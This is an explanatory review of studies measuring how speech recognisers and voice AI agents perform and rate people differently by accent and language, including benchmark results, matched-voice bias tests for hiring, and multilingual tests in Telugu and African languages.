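Word error rate predicted success with tool calls well across the eleven set-ups. Haq and colleagues measured this with the correlation r, which is −1 when success falls in a straight line as errors rise, and 0 when there is no straight-line relationship. Averaged over clean and degraded audio, r was −0.93. It was between −0.87 and −0.98 for three of the four accent groups, but only −0.29 for Scottish speakers.

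That exception came largely from one set-up. The recogniser Qwen3-ASR ran in two ways, once on whole recordings and once on one-second chunks, which lets an assistant start transcribing before the caller has finished. These are its word error rates over clean and degraded audio:

| Accent group | Whole recordings | One-second chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish | 11.4% | 22.2% |
| Southern English | 11.8% | 12.9% |
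| Other British | 11.1% | 13.3% |
| Non-British | 10.2% | 12.8% |

Chunking nearly doubled the error rate for Scottish speakers and made much less difference to everyone else. Haq and colleagues don't explain why. A bank that tested the recogniser on whole recordings and then launched it with chunking would have missed the problem.

The extra errors damaged the tool calls less than expected. In the chunked set-up, Qwen3-ASR mostly added filler and kept the important words. It kept "groceries" 86.8% of the time, compared with 76.3% for Whisper Turbo, which had a slightly higher overall error rate. The chunked set-up therefore made many word errors but still produced fairly good results for Scottish speakers. One such exception can weaken a correlation across only eleven set-ups, so the correlation of −0.29 shows little about Scottish accents in general.

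Scottish speakers had lower word error rates than the Southern English group in eight of Haq and colleagues' eleven set-ups, although the researchers had assumed that existing systems struggle with regional British accents, including Scottish. In GigaSpeechBench, by contrast, Scottish English was the hardest accent for nearly every system. That test used spontaneous YouTube speech, while the NatWest speakers read short requests and had no chance to use Scots words or grammar.

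The "Other British" group had the lowest success rate in most audio conditions with every system. It combined about 20 speakers from Northern Ireland, Manchester, Yorkshire, Wales and the Midlands. Haq and colleagues don't report success rates by accent, so readers can't tell how large the gap was or which of these callers the systems served worst.

Further training on British recordings narrowed the gaps in word error rate among the four groups, but it didn't always improve success with tool calls. For NVIDIA's Parakeet, the spread between the best and worst groups shrank from 2.7 to 1.7 percentage points, while success with tool calls stayed flat. For one version of NVIDIA's Nemotron, the spread shrank from 2.3 to 1.5 points, and success on clean audio rose from 75.5% to 78.2%.

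### Whole customer-service calls

In τ-Voice, the agent has to hold a conversation as well as understand requests. GPT-4.1 decides what the simulated caller says, and software from ElevenLabs speaks the words. The 278 tasks cover shops, airlines and telecom companies. On the 114 retail tasks, Ray and colleagues started with clean audio and American accents, then added one difficulty at a time:

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
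|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audio, American accents | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| Varied accents only | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| Noise only | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| Interruptions and other natural turn-taking only | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| Everything together | 30% | 45% | 39% |

On average, accents did more damage than noise or turn-taking, but the average loss of 10 points describes only OpenAI's agent.

The scores also vary by chance. xAI's agent did better with all the difficulties combined than with accents alone, and better with interruptions than without them. Ray and colleagues suggest that the difficulties partly offset one another, but ordinary variation between runs is at least as plausible. If the conditions were independent samples of 114 tasks each, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 12 points. xAI's 18-point loss is larger than that, but OpenAI's 11-point loss is less certain.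 Comparing the conditions task by task might settle it.

The voices may also differ in more than accent. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test and has published the descriptions it gives the voice software, which it adapted from the originals. The main American voice is calm and clear. The Bengali caller is slow and distracted and sounds far away, the Senegalese caller is hurried and annoyed, and the caller from Sichuan speaks fast. If the original voices differed in similar ways, the losses attributed to accent also include the effects of pace, mood and distance from the microphone. A fairer comparison would use one description and change only the accent.

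The text and voice scores in τ-Voice come from different models, so comparing them can be misleading. On the telecom tasks, xAI's voice agent completed 58%, which is 32 points below GPT-5's text score of 90% but 24 points above GPT-4.1's text score of 34%. Whether speech appears to lower or raise the score therefore depends on which text model is used as the baseline.

Real callers might also do worse than the simulated ones did. Ray and colleagues say their simulated caller is more patient than real people and has a perfect memory. It will spell an email address again when asked, while a person might hang up.

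### Newer scores and the audio behind them

Voice agents improved quickly after that study. Ray and colleagues report in a later post for their company, Sierra, that the best score on all 278 tasks rose from 30% for an OpenAI model released in August 2025 to 67% for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 in April 2026. They credit the last jump to a model that reasons before it acts.

The 67% appears to include accents. Ray and colleagues describe it as a jump of 29 points, which puts the previous best at 38%, the same as xAI's earlier score with noise, varied accents and interruptions together. Claw Times, a small news site, also says that the test included all three. The new agent did better under these difficult conditions than the 51% its predecessor scored with clean audio and American accents. The post gives no separate results for accents, so the accent gap could still be large.

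The newest scores come from Artificial Analysis, which runs the test itself. Its *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* puts Phonic 1 first with 79.9%. OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 follows with 74.5%, based on a single trial, and xAI's Grok Voice 3.0 has 71.6%.

Within Artificial Analysis's series, the rise is from 52.1% to 79.9%. The lower figure is the score for Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, according to BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads*, and the leaderboard still gives the same score for the model, now under the name Grok Voice 1.0. Sierra's 67% comes from a separate series, so it would be wrong to combine the two and report a rise from 67% to 80%.

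It isn't clear how much accented speech the 79.9% covers, because Artificial Analysis doesn't state which voices produced the published scores. The first version of its test lists two voices that represent standard English speakers and five others, four of them with strong accents. A second version uses only two designed voices, and its results aren't comparable with those of the first. The leaderboard apparently still shows the first version's results, since the old Grok score hasn't changed. Neither version comes with scores by accent, so a company can use the leaderboard to find a capable agent but not to check whether it works equally well for callers from Dhaka and Chicago.

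### Why the results differ

Compared with a US accent, other English accents lowered scores by less than 5 points in SD-QA and less than 2 in BiasInEar, but by as many as 18 in τ-Voice. The difference is partly due to what the tasks require. A system can answer a knowledge question despite mishearing a word, but in τ-Voice the most common problem was a wrong name or email address, which stops an agent from finding the account.

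The choice of systems probably matters just as much. The two tests agree on Google's models. Google's agent lost only a point to accents in τ-Voice, and its Gemini models were among the steady ones in BiasInEar. BiasInEar didn't test any models from OpenAI or xAI, whose agents had the larger losses in τ-Voice. All three agents in τ-Voice faced the same tasks, yet their accent losses differed by up to 17 points, a larger gap than the one between the two studies.

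The strength of the accents may explain some of the rest. The instructions for BiasInEar's voices just named an accent, while those that Artificial Analysis adapted from τ-Voice specify "strong" or "thick" ones. Nobody has measured how either set compares with real callers. CavaBench recorded real people, but they read prepared requests in a quiet setting, and most of its accent results are word error rates.

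A tester could separate these explanations by having the same speakers record both general knowledge questions and requests that depend on a name, a date or an amount, then giving all the recordings to every system. If every system showed an accent gap on the requests but not on the questions, the kind of task would be the likely cause. If one system had a gap on both and another had none, the bank would have a good reason to choose the second.

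## Testing whether models rate speakers differently by accent

A tester can mark a model's response to a request about the last sixty days of spending as right or wrong, but an interview answer has no correct rating. The tester instead has to compare the rating the model gives the answer with the rating it gives the same answer in another voice.

### Holding the words fixed

Sociolinguists made this kind of comparison with people long before anyone tried it on AI. In the matched-guise technique, as *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes it, they play recordings in different dialects or languages and ask listeners to judge the speakers. The matched-voice method puts a model in the listener's place. The tester takes a script, such as "A customer didn't recognise a payment, so I stayed on the line until we'd traced it", has people with different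 accents record it, and gives every recording to the model with the same instructions. Then, for each script:

rating gap = R<sub>S</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>

R<sub>S</sub> is the average rating for speakers with the comparison accent, and R<sub>A</sub> is the average for speakers with another accent. Both groups say the same words, so the wording can't explain the difference between the two averages.

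A text-only test can't show whether a model rates speakers differently by accent, because speakers who read the same script produce the same transcript, but it can detect prejudice about wording. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports that language models associate different English dialects with different stereotypes. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) gave language models interview transcripts from 100 British and 100 Indian job seekers, and the Indian transcripts consistently scored lower. The models saw only text, so the difference came from what the candidates said or how they phrased it. If a tester played the original interviews to a model, the scores would combine that difference with any effect of accent.

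A model can have a word error rate of zero for every speaker and still rate them differently by accent, so a transcription test isn't enough. A matched cascade is a good control because its text model receives the same transcript for each voice and should give the same rating, apart from random variation. If the speech model's ratings differ and the cascade's don't, the difference comes from the sound.

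The tester also has to decide whether to present candidates to the model one at a time or together. *Side-by-side Comparison* tested this with pairs of tweets that had the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard English. Models showed more bias when they compared the two versions directly than when they rated each one alone. The test therefore needs to match how the employer will use the model, whether to score applicants separately or to rank them against each other.

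### Ratings of job candidates

The University of Washington study *The Cost of Sounding Different* (2026) applied the method to hiring. Four models, including ones from Google and OpenAI, rated candidates' spoken answers in five accents, scoring delivery and content on seven-point scales. Chinese and Nigerian speakers got lower scores even though the models could transcribe their words accurately.

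When the researchers repeated the test with recordings of 52 people, the disparities grew, so a fault in the voice generator is unlikely to have caused the result. The disparities may have grown because the generator had softened the accents, as cloning software seems to do. But the recordings covered five accents, with only about ten people for each, and people reading aloud in a second language may also read more slowly or less smoothly, which could account for some of the extra disparity.

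Accurate transcription makes it less likely that the models misheard, but doesn't rule it out, because a model that can write down every word when asked to transcribe may still miss some when asked for a rating. A tester can check by supplying the correct transcript along with the audio. If the gap in ratings stays the same, mishearing isn't the cause.

Even a small gap in ratings can matter when an employer uses a cut-off. Suppose ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, and 20% of American-accented candidates score high enough to get an invitation. If candidates with another accent score 0.3 points lower on average, only about 13% of them will get one.

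A single answer may not reveal every bias either. *Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations* (2025) continues the interview over several turns, and gives an example in which this exposes a bias in the hiring decision that one turn would have missed.

The speaker's face may also affect a model's rating in video interviews. In *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues paired identical recordings of native speakers with pictures of people of different races to see whether a face changes how a model rates someone's command of the language. They found different patterns in English and Korean. A tester who wants to isolate accent should leave out the video, then test its effect separately if the employer uses it.

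### When a lower rating could be fair

A lower delivery score isn't always a sign of prejudice, because call handlers have to be understood. Axios lists clarity among the qualities that companies use AI to score in interviews. If the bank's customers really can't follow a candidate, the bank has a reason to consider that when hiring.

Evidence that customers would struggle to understand a candidate has to come from listeners, not from the model, because a model may fail to recognize words that customers would easily understand. The tester can have people who resemble the bank's customers write down what each candidate said. If these listeners get the words right for every accent, unintelligibility can't justify the lower score.

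Listeners may understand every word and still find an accent tiring. An article in Harvard Business Review (2026) reports an experiment in which accented speech took more mental effort to follow and made speakers seem less warm and trustworthy. Whether an employer may hold either effect against a candidate is partly a moral question. The effort depends on the listener as much as the speaker, and people get used to an accent. A lower rating for warmth is harder to justify, because the speaker hasn't behaved any less warmly.

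A lower content score is much harder to defend. If two candidates say the same words, their content is the same, so any difference in score means at least one score is wrong. The error may have an innocent cause. The instructions may be so vague that the model counts how confident a person sounds as part of "a strong answer", or the model may have misheard the words. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) found that errors in subtitles lowered people's ratings of both the speaker and what he said. A tester can remove both causes by defining content precisely and providing a correct transcript. If the gap remains, the voice itself is affecting the content score.

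Some ratings are predictions, so a tester can check whether a lower score was accurate. *Foreign Accents and Employer Beliefs* (2025) measures workers' performance in mathematics and verbal reasoning, then has employers estimate it. Some employers hear the worker's accent, and others hear audio that hides it. The same design would work for a model. If the model gave lower estimates of mathematical ability when the accent was audible, and those workers' measured ability was no lower, its estimates would be wrong.

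### Polite answers that help less

An assistant can also treat speakers unequally by giving some of them worse advice. Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Voice Behind the Words*, tested this with 40 questions about situations such as negotiating a salary, renting a home and reporting a safety problem. They wrote a second version of each question with hesitations, then generated all 80 versions as speech in 12 cloned voices, a man's and a woman's for each of six accents. Three open speech models each answered every clip, which gave 2,880 answers.

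Gemini 3 Flash then compared the answers in three ways, and 18 people compared them in a fourth. Neither the model nor the people were told which accent had prompted each answer.

| Judge | Method | Result for helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Scored each answer from 1 to 5 | No significant effect of accent overall (p = 0.33) |
| Gemini | Compared two answers at a time | Answers to Eastern European voices won 142 comparisons and lost 192; the rest were ties |
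| Gemini | Picked the best and worst of six | No accent significantly different from US English |
| People | Picked the best and worst of four | Answers to Eastern European and Chinese voices significantly worse than answers to US voices |

The models were about equally polite to everyone. When Gemini compared answers for respectfulness, 88% of the comparisons were ties. The less helpful answers were mostly vague and short. Answers rated 1 or 2 for helpfulness had a median length of 269 characters, compared with 517 for those rated 4 or 5. A caller who hears only their own answer can't tell that someone else got a fuller one.

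The human results come from a model that gives each accent a worth, π, where the worths add up to 1. The chance that people prefer an answer to accent a over an answer to accent b is

P(a preferred to b) = π<sub>a</sub> / (π<sub>a</sub> + π<sub>b</sub>)

US English had a worth of 0.202 and Eastern European 0.114, so people would prefer the answer to the US voice over the answer to the Eastern European one about 64% of the time. Indian English had the highest worth, 0.249, and southern British English was below US English at 0.152. This isn't the ranking one would expect if the models simply favoured native speakers.

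Gemini's preferences were in roughly the same direction but weaker. On 44 sets of answers that both judged, Gemini and the people chose the same worst answer 61% of the time and the same best answer 52% of the time (guessing would give 25%). The people produced more rankings than Gemini (420 against 238), which makes statistical significance easier to reach, but the gaps between their preferences were also larger. So a tester who relies only on a judge model may understate or miss a gap. Gemini's 1-to-5 scores were the least sensitive measure, partly because many answers got a 3.

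The study's biggest weakness is that it represents each group with only one cloned voice. Answers to the Eastern European woman were the least helpful, with 41.7% rated 1 or 2, compared with 25.0% for the southern British woman. The 240 answers behind the first figure show reliably that the models responded poorly to that voice, but they show very little about other Eastern European women. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of accent from that of the individual speaker or faults in the cloning.

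They also argue that the models understood all the accents about equally well, which is true of two of the three models. OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni had word error rates between 5.8% and 9.1% for every accent. The third model, LFM2-Audio, had error rates of 15.1% for southern British English and 57.4% for Eastern European, and it also had the largest gap in helpfulness, 0.59 points between the same two accents. Its error rates are unreliable because it sometimes answered the question instead of transcribing it. Still, poor comprehension could explain a good part of its gap. Qwen3-Omni, the best of the three, had a gap of only 0.14 points and produced four of the 879 answers rated 1 or 2.

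A companion study with the same voices makes the result for the Eastern European woman look less settled, because whether LFM2-Audio served her worse than the man depends on the measure. In *From Seeing it to Experiencing it*, Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues (2026) used no judge and instead measured each answer's length and how closely it matched the topic of the question. LFM2-Audio's answers to the woman were 18 words shorter than its answers to the man, but they stayed closer to the topic (0.77 against 0.65 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match).

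The companion study also separates two kinds of harm. One is a failed interaction, in which the system misunderstands, goes off topic or gives up. The other is a coherent answer whose content differs because of who is speaking, such as advice to aim for a lower salary. When people judged selected answers for the study, several objected to one that asked the user to repeat the question in English, although they had found the speaker perfectly clear. Better speech processing might fix this first kind of harm, but it wouldn't necessarily fix the second.

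### Open-ended answers to real recordings

*VIBE* tests for the second kind of harm with many more speakers. Its main accent test uses recordings from the Speech Accent Archive of 406 people reading the same paragraph. Their first languages are Spanish, Arabic, Mandarin, French, Korean and Russian. Twelve speech models were given each recording and did five tasks: suggest hobbies for the speaker, write a story, review a job candidate, cast an actor and profile a luxury shopper. Another model turned each answer into labels, such as an occupation or a budget. A person checked 2,280 of these labels and agreed with 97.2% of them.

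The score measures how much the labels differ between accents. For each label, the researchers work out how often the model uses it for each group, take the average over the groups, and measure how far each group is from that average:

TVD = (1/G) Σ<sub>g</sub> ½ Σ<sub>v</sub> |P<sub>g</sub>(v) − P̄(v)|

normalised score = 100 × TVD / (1 − 1/G)

G is the number of groups, P<sub>g</sub>(v) is the share of group g that gets label v, and P̄(v) is the average share. Suppose there are two groups and two hobbies. The model suggests cooking to 60% of one group and 40% of the other, and hiking to everyone else. Each group is 0.1 away from the average, and dividing by ½ gives a score of 20. So with two groups the score is just the percentage of answers that would have to change to make the groups alike. (This also means that *VIBE* overstates its highest score, 46 for hobbies suggested to men and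 women, in saying that the two groups barely overlap. They share 54% of the distribution.)

Chance alone produces a score above zero, because no two groups of speakers get exactly the same labels. The researchers therefore shuffled the speakers among the accents 10,000 times to see what scores chance would give. They shuffled whole speakers, not single recordings, since many recordings of one person don't amount to many people. Here are the average scores, and the number of models whose score was significant after correction for the many comparisons:

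| Task | Archive, average score | Archive, significant | L2-ARCTIC, average score | L2-ARCTIC, significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hobbies | 12.3 | 6 of 12 | 8.3 | 7 of 12 |
| Profiling a shopper | 11.7 | 3 of 12 | 6.3 | 8 of 12 |
| Writing a story | 9.9 | 6 of 12 | 6.0 | 7 of 12 |
| Casting an actor | 8.3 | 3 of 12 | 4.6 | 9 of 12 |
| Reviewing a candidate | 2.3 | 1 of 12 | 2.0 | 7 of 12 |

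*VIBE* concludes that bias is pervasive, because every model had at least four significant results. Most of those were for gender, where 53 of 60 results were significant. For accent in the archive, 19 of 60 were significant, and two models had none. A higher score isn't necessarily stronger evidence of bias. One of Google's small Gemma models scored 16.4 for hobbies, which chance could explain, while Step-Audio 2 mini's score of 5.6 was significant.

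The repeat on L2-ARCTIC makes the accent result more convincing. The collection has only four speakers for each first language, but each speaker reads 400 sentences, and 38 of the 60 results were significant. The models that varied most with accent on one collection also tended to vary most on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.76. DeSTA, a speech model built on Llama 3.1 8B, varied the most on both. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which had the highest score of all for hobbies in the archive, 22.5, had no significant results on L2-ARCTIC.

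The low scores for job candidates don't necessarily contradict the University of Washington study, because the two tests gave models different tasks. *VIBE* told the models they were hearing an interview response, but the recording was a paragraph about a shopping list. Most models gave every candidate middling competence and average pay. They would have more room to be unfair if they had a real answer to assess. As the researchers point out, a low score doesn't establish fairness, because a model can get one by ignoring the speaker.

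*VIBE* includes no American or British speakers for comparison in its accent test, so it can't show whether second-language speakers fare worse. Its score also doesn't show which group, if any, a difference harms. A model could get the same score for suggesting chess to Russians and cooking to French people as for giving one group rich characters and the other poor ones. Someone has to read the labels to judge whether a difference is harmful and to whom. The paper does this for men and women, whose stories featured mechanics and nurses respectively, but not for accents.

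Differences in the recordings could also contribute. If the archive's uneven recording conditions vary with first language, shuffling speakers won't reveal it.

### Finding out what in the voice matters

A study of gender shows how a tester could get closer to the cause. Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, matched men and women on accent, all British or American, so their results say nothing about accent itself. They used 1,370 recordings, in pairs with the same words, and asked eight models to choose between terms such as "logical" and "emotional" or "lawyer" and "legal assistant" for the speaker. They scored the choices with a log odds ratio:

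LOR = log [(M<sub>m</sub> × F<sub>f</sub>) / (M<sub>f</sub> × F<sub>m</sub>)]

M<sub>m</sub> is the number of times men got the stereotypically male term, and M<sub>f</sub> is the number of times women did. F<sub>f</sub> is the number of times women got the stereotypically female term, and F<sub>m</sub> is the number of times men did. A score of zero means no association.

For occupations, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 0.63. If the model had used both terms equally often overall, that score would mean men got the male term about 58% of the time and women 42%. Three of the eight models showed no significant bias.

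Holtermann and colleagues then gave the models the same words as text, with a man's or woman's name in front. Gemini's score fell to 0.23, or about 53% against 47%. Voices had a stronger effect than names in nearly all the models. Adding this text test to the matched-voice method helps show how much of a bias the text model already has. For accents, a tester could write "a speaker from Nigeria says" before the transcript. The comparison would be rough, since a label and a voice give different amounts of information, but if a model marks speakers down with the label as well as with the voice, it has a problem that better audio training won't solve.

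The models chose more stereotypically female terms for higher voices. In the most informative test, Holtermann and colleagues changed only the pitch, lowering the highest voices to match the lowest. Gemini then chose the female adjective 47.1% of the time, almost the same as for naturally low voices (46.6%), so pitch itself was driving the choice.

A tester can't adjust accent with a single setting, as with pitch, but can adjust features that often go with it. Pace is a good one to try, because Wei and colleagues found that changing the speed of clips affected models' answers noticeably more than changing the volume. If slowing the American candidates to the pace of the Chinese ones lowers their ratings by as much as the original gap between the groups, the model is reacting to pace. The Chinese speakers would still get lower ratings, but the remedy would be different.

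Asking a model about a speaker's accent is no substitute for these tests. The three models in *The Voice Behind the Words* identified the accent correctly in 19.4% of cases, barely above the 16.7% expected from guessing, and labeled nearly every speaker American. GPT-4o Audio refused to identify whether a speaker was a man or a woman.

The models that distinguished men from women most accurately also showed the most gender bias, and most of them were larger models. In contrast, the best model had the smallest gap in helpfulness between accents. These results may differ because the two kinds of harm have different causes. A weaker model could give some speakers less helpful answers because it recognizes their speech poorly. A stronger model could recognize everyone's speech but also detect more about the speaker, which can affect its responses. This explanation is only a guess based on a few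 models, but it's a reason not to assume that accent bias in ratings will disappear as speech recognition improves.

In a survey of 1,000 Americans by Holtermann and colleagues, 34% said they would use chatbots more if they could talk to them, but 43.6% said they would avoid a voice system that inferred traits such as gender or ethnicity to shape its answers. Strong concern was about five times as common among people who had never used a chatbot as among daily users. These are stated intentions, and people may not be able to act on them if, for example, their doctor's surgery uses AI to answer the phone.

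### Small differences and differences that help

When a test finds no gap between accents, that result applies only to the accents it included. In *VoiceBBQ*, Choi, Oh and colleagues turned a set of questions about social stereotypes into speech and compared American and British voices, among other things. They describe LLaMA-Omni as amplifying accent bias and Qwen2-Audio as dampening it. But in seven question categories, including age, nationality and race, LLaMA-Omni's bias scores differed between the two accents by no more than about 0.05, and Qwen2-Audio's by less than 0.03.

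*VoiceBBQ* found one much larger difference, in LLaMA-Omni's answers to questions about race and social class combined. When the passage contained the answer, the model was right 38.9% of the time with American voices and 63.4% with British ones. On the matching questions where the right response was that nobody could tell, its accuracy was 99.7% with American voices and 83.9% with British ones. The British voices seem to have made the model more likely to give a definite answer, which helped on the first set of questions and hurt on the second. The bias scores alone would not have shown this.

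American and British accents are also where one would least expect prejudice. Researchers writing for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, found that people assessing job candidates showed no prejudice between these two accents but strong prejudice between American and Chinese ones. The University of Washington study found much the same pattern in models. A test that finds no difference between American and British accents is therefore weak evidence about how a model rates Nigerian or Chinese accents.

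An accent sometimes improves a model's answers. *MMA-ASIA* (2025) asked questions about particular Asian countries in standard English and in local accents. Alibaba's Qwen did better with the local accent for six countries, and Google's Gemini did for five. Qwen's gains included 2.8% for Indonesian accents and 3.6% for Japanese ones. The researchers think the accent hints at which country the question is about. The gains are small, so some may be due to chance.

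If the explanation is right, *VIBE*'s rule that a fair model gives every accent the same range of answers is too strict for some questions. Someone with an Indonesian accent who asks about public holidays may want to hear about Indonesian ones, or may have lived in Leeds for thirty years and want British ones. The rule fits much better when accent is irrelevant to the task, such as scoring the content of a fixed interview answer. Before looking at the results, testers should decide whether accent is relevant to the task and write down which differences would count as harm. For example, they might count a lower rating or salary, but not a different hobby.

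## Testing people in their own language

A test of accented English includes only people who speak English well enough to record the items. It doesn't cover a bank customer in Hyderabad who would ask a question in Telugu, a language of southern India. If the bank's assistant does well on Telugu speakers' English, the bank has learned that it works for customers who switch to English, which some can't do and others would rather not do.

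A written test in Telugu wouldn't fill the gap. *Why models can't answer if the question is about Africa* (2026), from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, points out that many African languages are mainly spoken, and that people who can read often learned in English or French. So someone who speaks Oromo all day may never type a question in it.

### Four versions of the same question

The design resembles the earlier one for isolating an accent, but it varies the language as well as the form of the question. Each symbol stands for the score in that condition:

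| | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Own language | O<sub>T</sub> | O<sub>S</sub> |
| English | E<sub>T</sub> | E<sub>S</sub> |

The same people record O<sub>S</sub> and E<sub>S</sub>, so the English has their accent. Four differences are useful:

- O<sub>T</sub> − O<sub>S</sub> is the loss from speech in the person's own language.
- E<sub>T</sub> − E<sub>S</sub> is the loss from speech in accented English. It combines the text-speech gap and the accent gap, because nobody here speaks English in the comparison accent.
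- E<sub>T</sub> − O<sub>T</sub> is the language gap in writing.
- E<sub>S</sub> − O<sub>S</sub> is the language gap in speech. This one matters most to a bilingual caller, who has to choose a language.

They are related:

E<sub>S</sub> − O<sub>S</sub> = (E<sub>T</sub> − O<sub>T</sub>) + [(O<sub>T</sub> − O<sub>S</sub>) − (E<sub>T</sub> − E<sub>S</sub>)]

The term in square brackets is the extra loss from speech in the person's own language, compared with speech in English. A tester who compares languages only in writing will miss it.

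### Telugu questions and their translations

Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues (2026), in *VākQA*, tested three of the four conditions, leaving out accented English. They took 2,001 short factual questions from Telugu quiz videos on YouTube, and people translated them into English. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the questions, and Gemini also rated the answers from 1 to 5 against a reference answer. These are the average ratings:

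| What the model received | Rating |
|---|---|
| Telugu text | 3.63 |
| English text, translated by people | 3.52 |
| Telugu speech | 3.28 |
| Telugu transcript from a Seamless recogniser | 3.40 |
| Telugu transcript from IndicWhisper | 3.09 |
| English text, translated by software | 2.74 or 3.05, depending on the software |

Switching from Telugu text to human-translated English made 18.8% of the answers worse (about 376 questions) and 16.5% better (about 330). Chance could explain a difference that small, so this model seems to answer questions about as well in written Telugu as in written English.

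The translation itself caused some of the changes. One question was about "our country's first satellite". When asked in Telugu, Gemini took the country to be India and correctly answered Aryabhata, but it answered Sputnik when asked in English. The translator could have written "India's first satellite", but that would state something the Telugu only implies. That wording would be better for comparing what a model knows in the two languages. "Our country's" is more realistic for predicting what happens when a Telugu speaker switches to English, because that's probably what the person would say.

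Translating a question into English can also help. Gemini answered "geology" when asked in Telugu for the name of the study of soil, but gave the right answer, "pedology", when asked in English. The Telugu reference answer is the English word written in Telugu script, so the question partly tested English vocabulary.

Machine translation lowered ratings much more than human translation did. With the weaker of the two translation systems, the rating for questions about culture fell from 3.76 to 2.42. A tester who used that system to produce the English version of the test would conclude that Gemini is far better in Telugu than in English, even though bad translations caused most of the difference.

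Weaker models, by contrast, did better on translated questions. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.41 on the Telugu text and 2.08 or 2.21 on machine translations of it. When a model handles Telugu very poorly, a flawed English question is still easier for it than a correct Telugu one. A bank that puts a translation step in front of its assistant should retest that step whenever it changes the model, since translation may have helped the old model but hurt the new one.

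### What speech changed in Telugu

When Gemini heard the questions instead of reading them, 21.2% of its answers (about 424) got worse, 13.1% (about 262) got better, and 65.7% did not change. The gap between worse and better answers is too large to be chance. One question was about the state fruit of Telangana. Gemini answered "mango" from the text but "Bathukamma", a festival, from the recording. The Telugu word for fruit is *pandu* and the word for festival is *panduga*, so the model probably heard an extra syllable. The mistake produced a sensible question with a different answer, as when "sixty" is heard as "sixteen".

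The Seamless cascade did better than direct speech. Only 11.9% of answers were worse with its transcripts than with the correct text, although the recogniser had a word error rate of 30%. Some transcription errors still led to wrong answers. In one case, the recogniser got the word for ringworm wrong, which turned a question about the cause of ringworm into nonsense about hunting, and Gemini answered "heat" instead of "fungus".

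The test favours both cascades, though. Akkiraju and colleagues used Seamless to find the questions in the videos and IndicWhisper to mark where each one started and ended, so a question that either recogniser transcribed very badly was less likely to reach the test. The IndicWhisper cascade still did worse than direct speech.

Word error rates also aren't directly comparable across languages. A 30% rate means something different in Telugu than in English, because Telugu packs more into each word. The Telugu questions average 7.2 words and their English translations 9.9, so a single word with a wrong ending counts as a larger share of the sentence. Measured by characters instead of words, the Seamless error rate was 10%.

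### Judges that don't know the language well

When a model answers in its user's own language, the answers have to be graded in that language. Akkiraju and colleagues had five native Telugu speakers rate 400 answers, then compared several automatic judges against those ratings. Gemini's scores agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.37 for exact matching. But Gemini scored good answers lower than people did and bad answers higher, which would make the measured gap between two conditions smaller.

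Google's smaller Gemma 3 12B also looked like a reasonable judge, at 0.81. But when it replaced Gemini as the judge of Gemini's 2,001 answers, 46% of the ratings went down and 21% went up. When asked for the date of World Meteorological Day, Gemini wrote "23" where the reference answer had "twenty-three". Gemini rated this correct answer 5, but Gemma rated it 1. Each language therefore needs its own sample of human ratings, as each accent does.

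### Fifteen African languages in all four conditions

*Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) covers all four conditions. Native speakers in 12 countries wrote about 7,500 questions in 15 African languages and in English, each about a picture, on local topics such as food, clothes and landmarks. They also read the questions aloud in both languages, though Sesotho and Zulu have no English recordings. The multiple-choice results below are averages over the 13 languages with all four conditions, and guessing would score 25%.

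| Model | Own-language text | Own-language speech | English text | Accented English speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.2% | 73.4% | 78.9% | 81.6% |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 42.1% | 29.0% | 52.8% | 38.6% |
| Gemma 3n 2B | 40.6% | 27.9% | 49.2% | 34.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 32.1% | 29.3% | 48.7% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 31.7% | 29.2% | 48.8% | 48.7% |

Gemini's gap between people's own language and English is 0.6 points in writing and 8.2 in speech. Judged by a written test alone, it would seem to serve people almost equally well in both. It would look even better on a test of accented English, where it scored highest.

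In people's own languages, the larger Qwen model scored only 2.8 points lower with speech than with text, a smaller drop than Gemini's, but it was barely above guessing even with text. Its language gap in speech is 22 points.

The difference between Gemini's text and speech scores also varied widely by language. In Igbo, its score fell from 79.4% with text to 56.5% with speech. In Hausa, another Nigerian language, it scored about 82% with both. But Tonja and colleagues list only one annotator for each language, so the Igbo result may reflect that person's voice or microphone as much as the language.

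The comparison between text and speech is the weakest part of the test. Gemini scored 14 points higher on spoken English than on written English for both the Somali questions and those from Malawi, and hearing a question shouldn't make it that much easier. Reviewers had to check that the correct option always came first in the recording, so a model that favoured the first option would have scored higher in speech unless the researchers reordered the options. The spoken conditions also seem to contain fewer questions, since the scores for Kikuyu, a Kenyan language, fit about 380 questions in speech and 495 in writing. The gaps between English and the local language within speech and within writing are more reliable, because each compares nearly the same questions.

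The order of the options can't explain Gemini's language gap in speech either, because the gap also appears without options. When Gemini had to produce the answer itself, with no hint about the country, it got 38.4% right from English text and 37.5% from own-language text. From speech, it got 43.9% right in English and 32.4% in people's own languages, a gap of 11.5 points. GPT-4o-mini judged these answers and may have been harsher on some languages than others. When bilingual speakers checked a sample of the written answers, they rated Gemini higher in people's own languages than in English.

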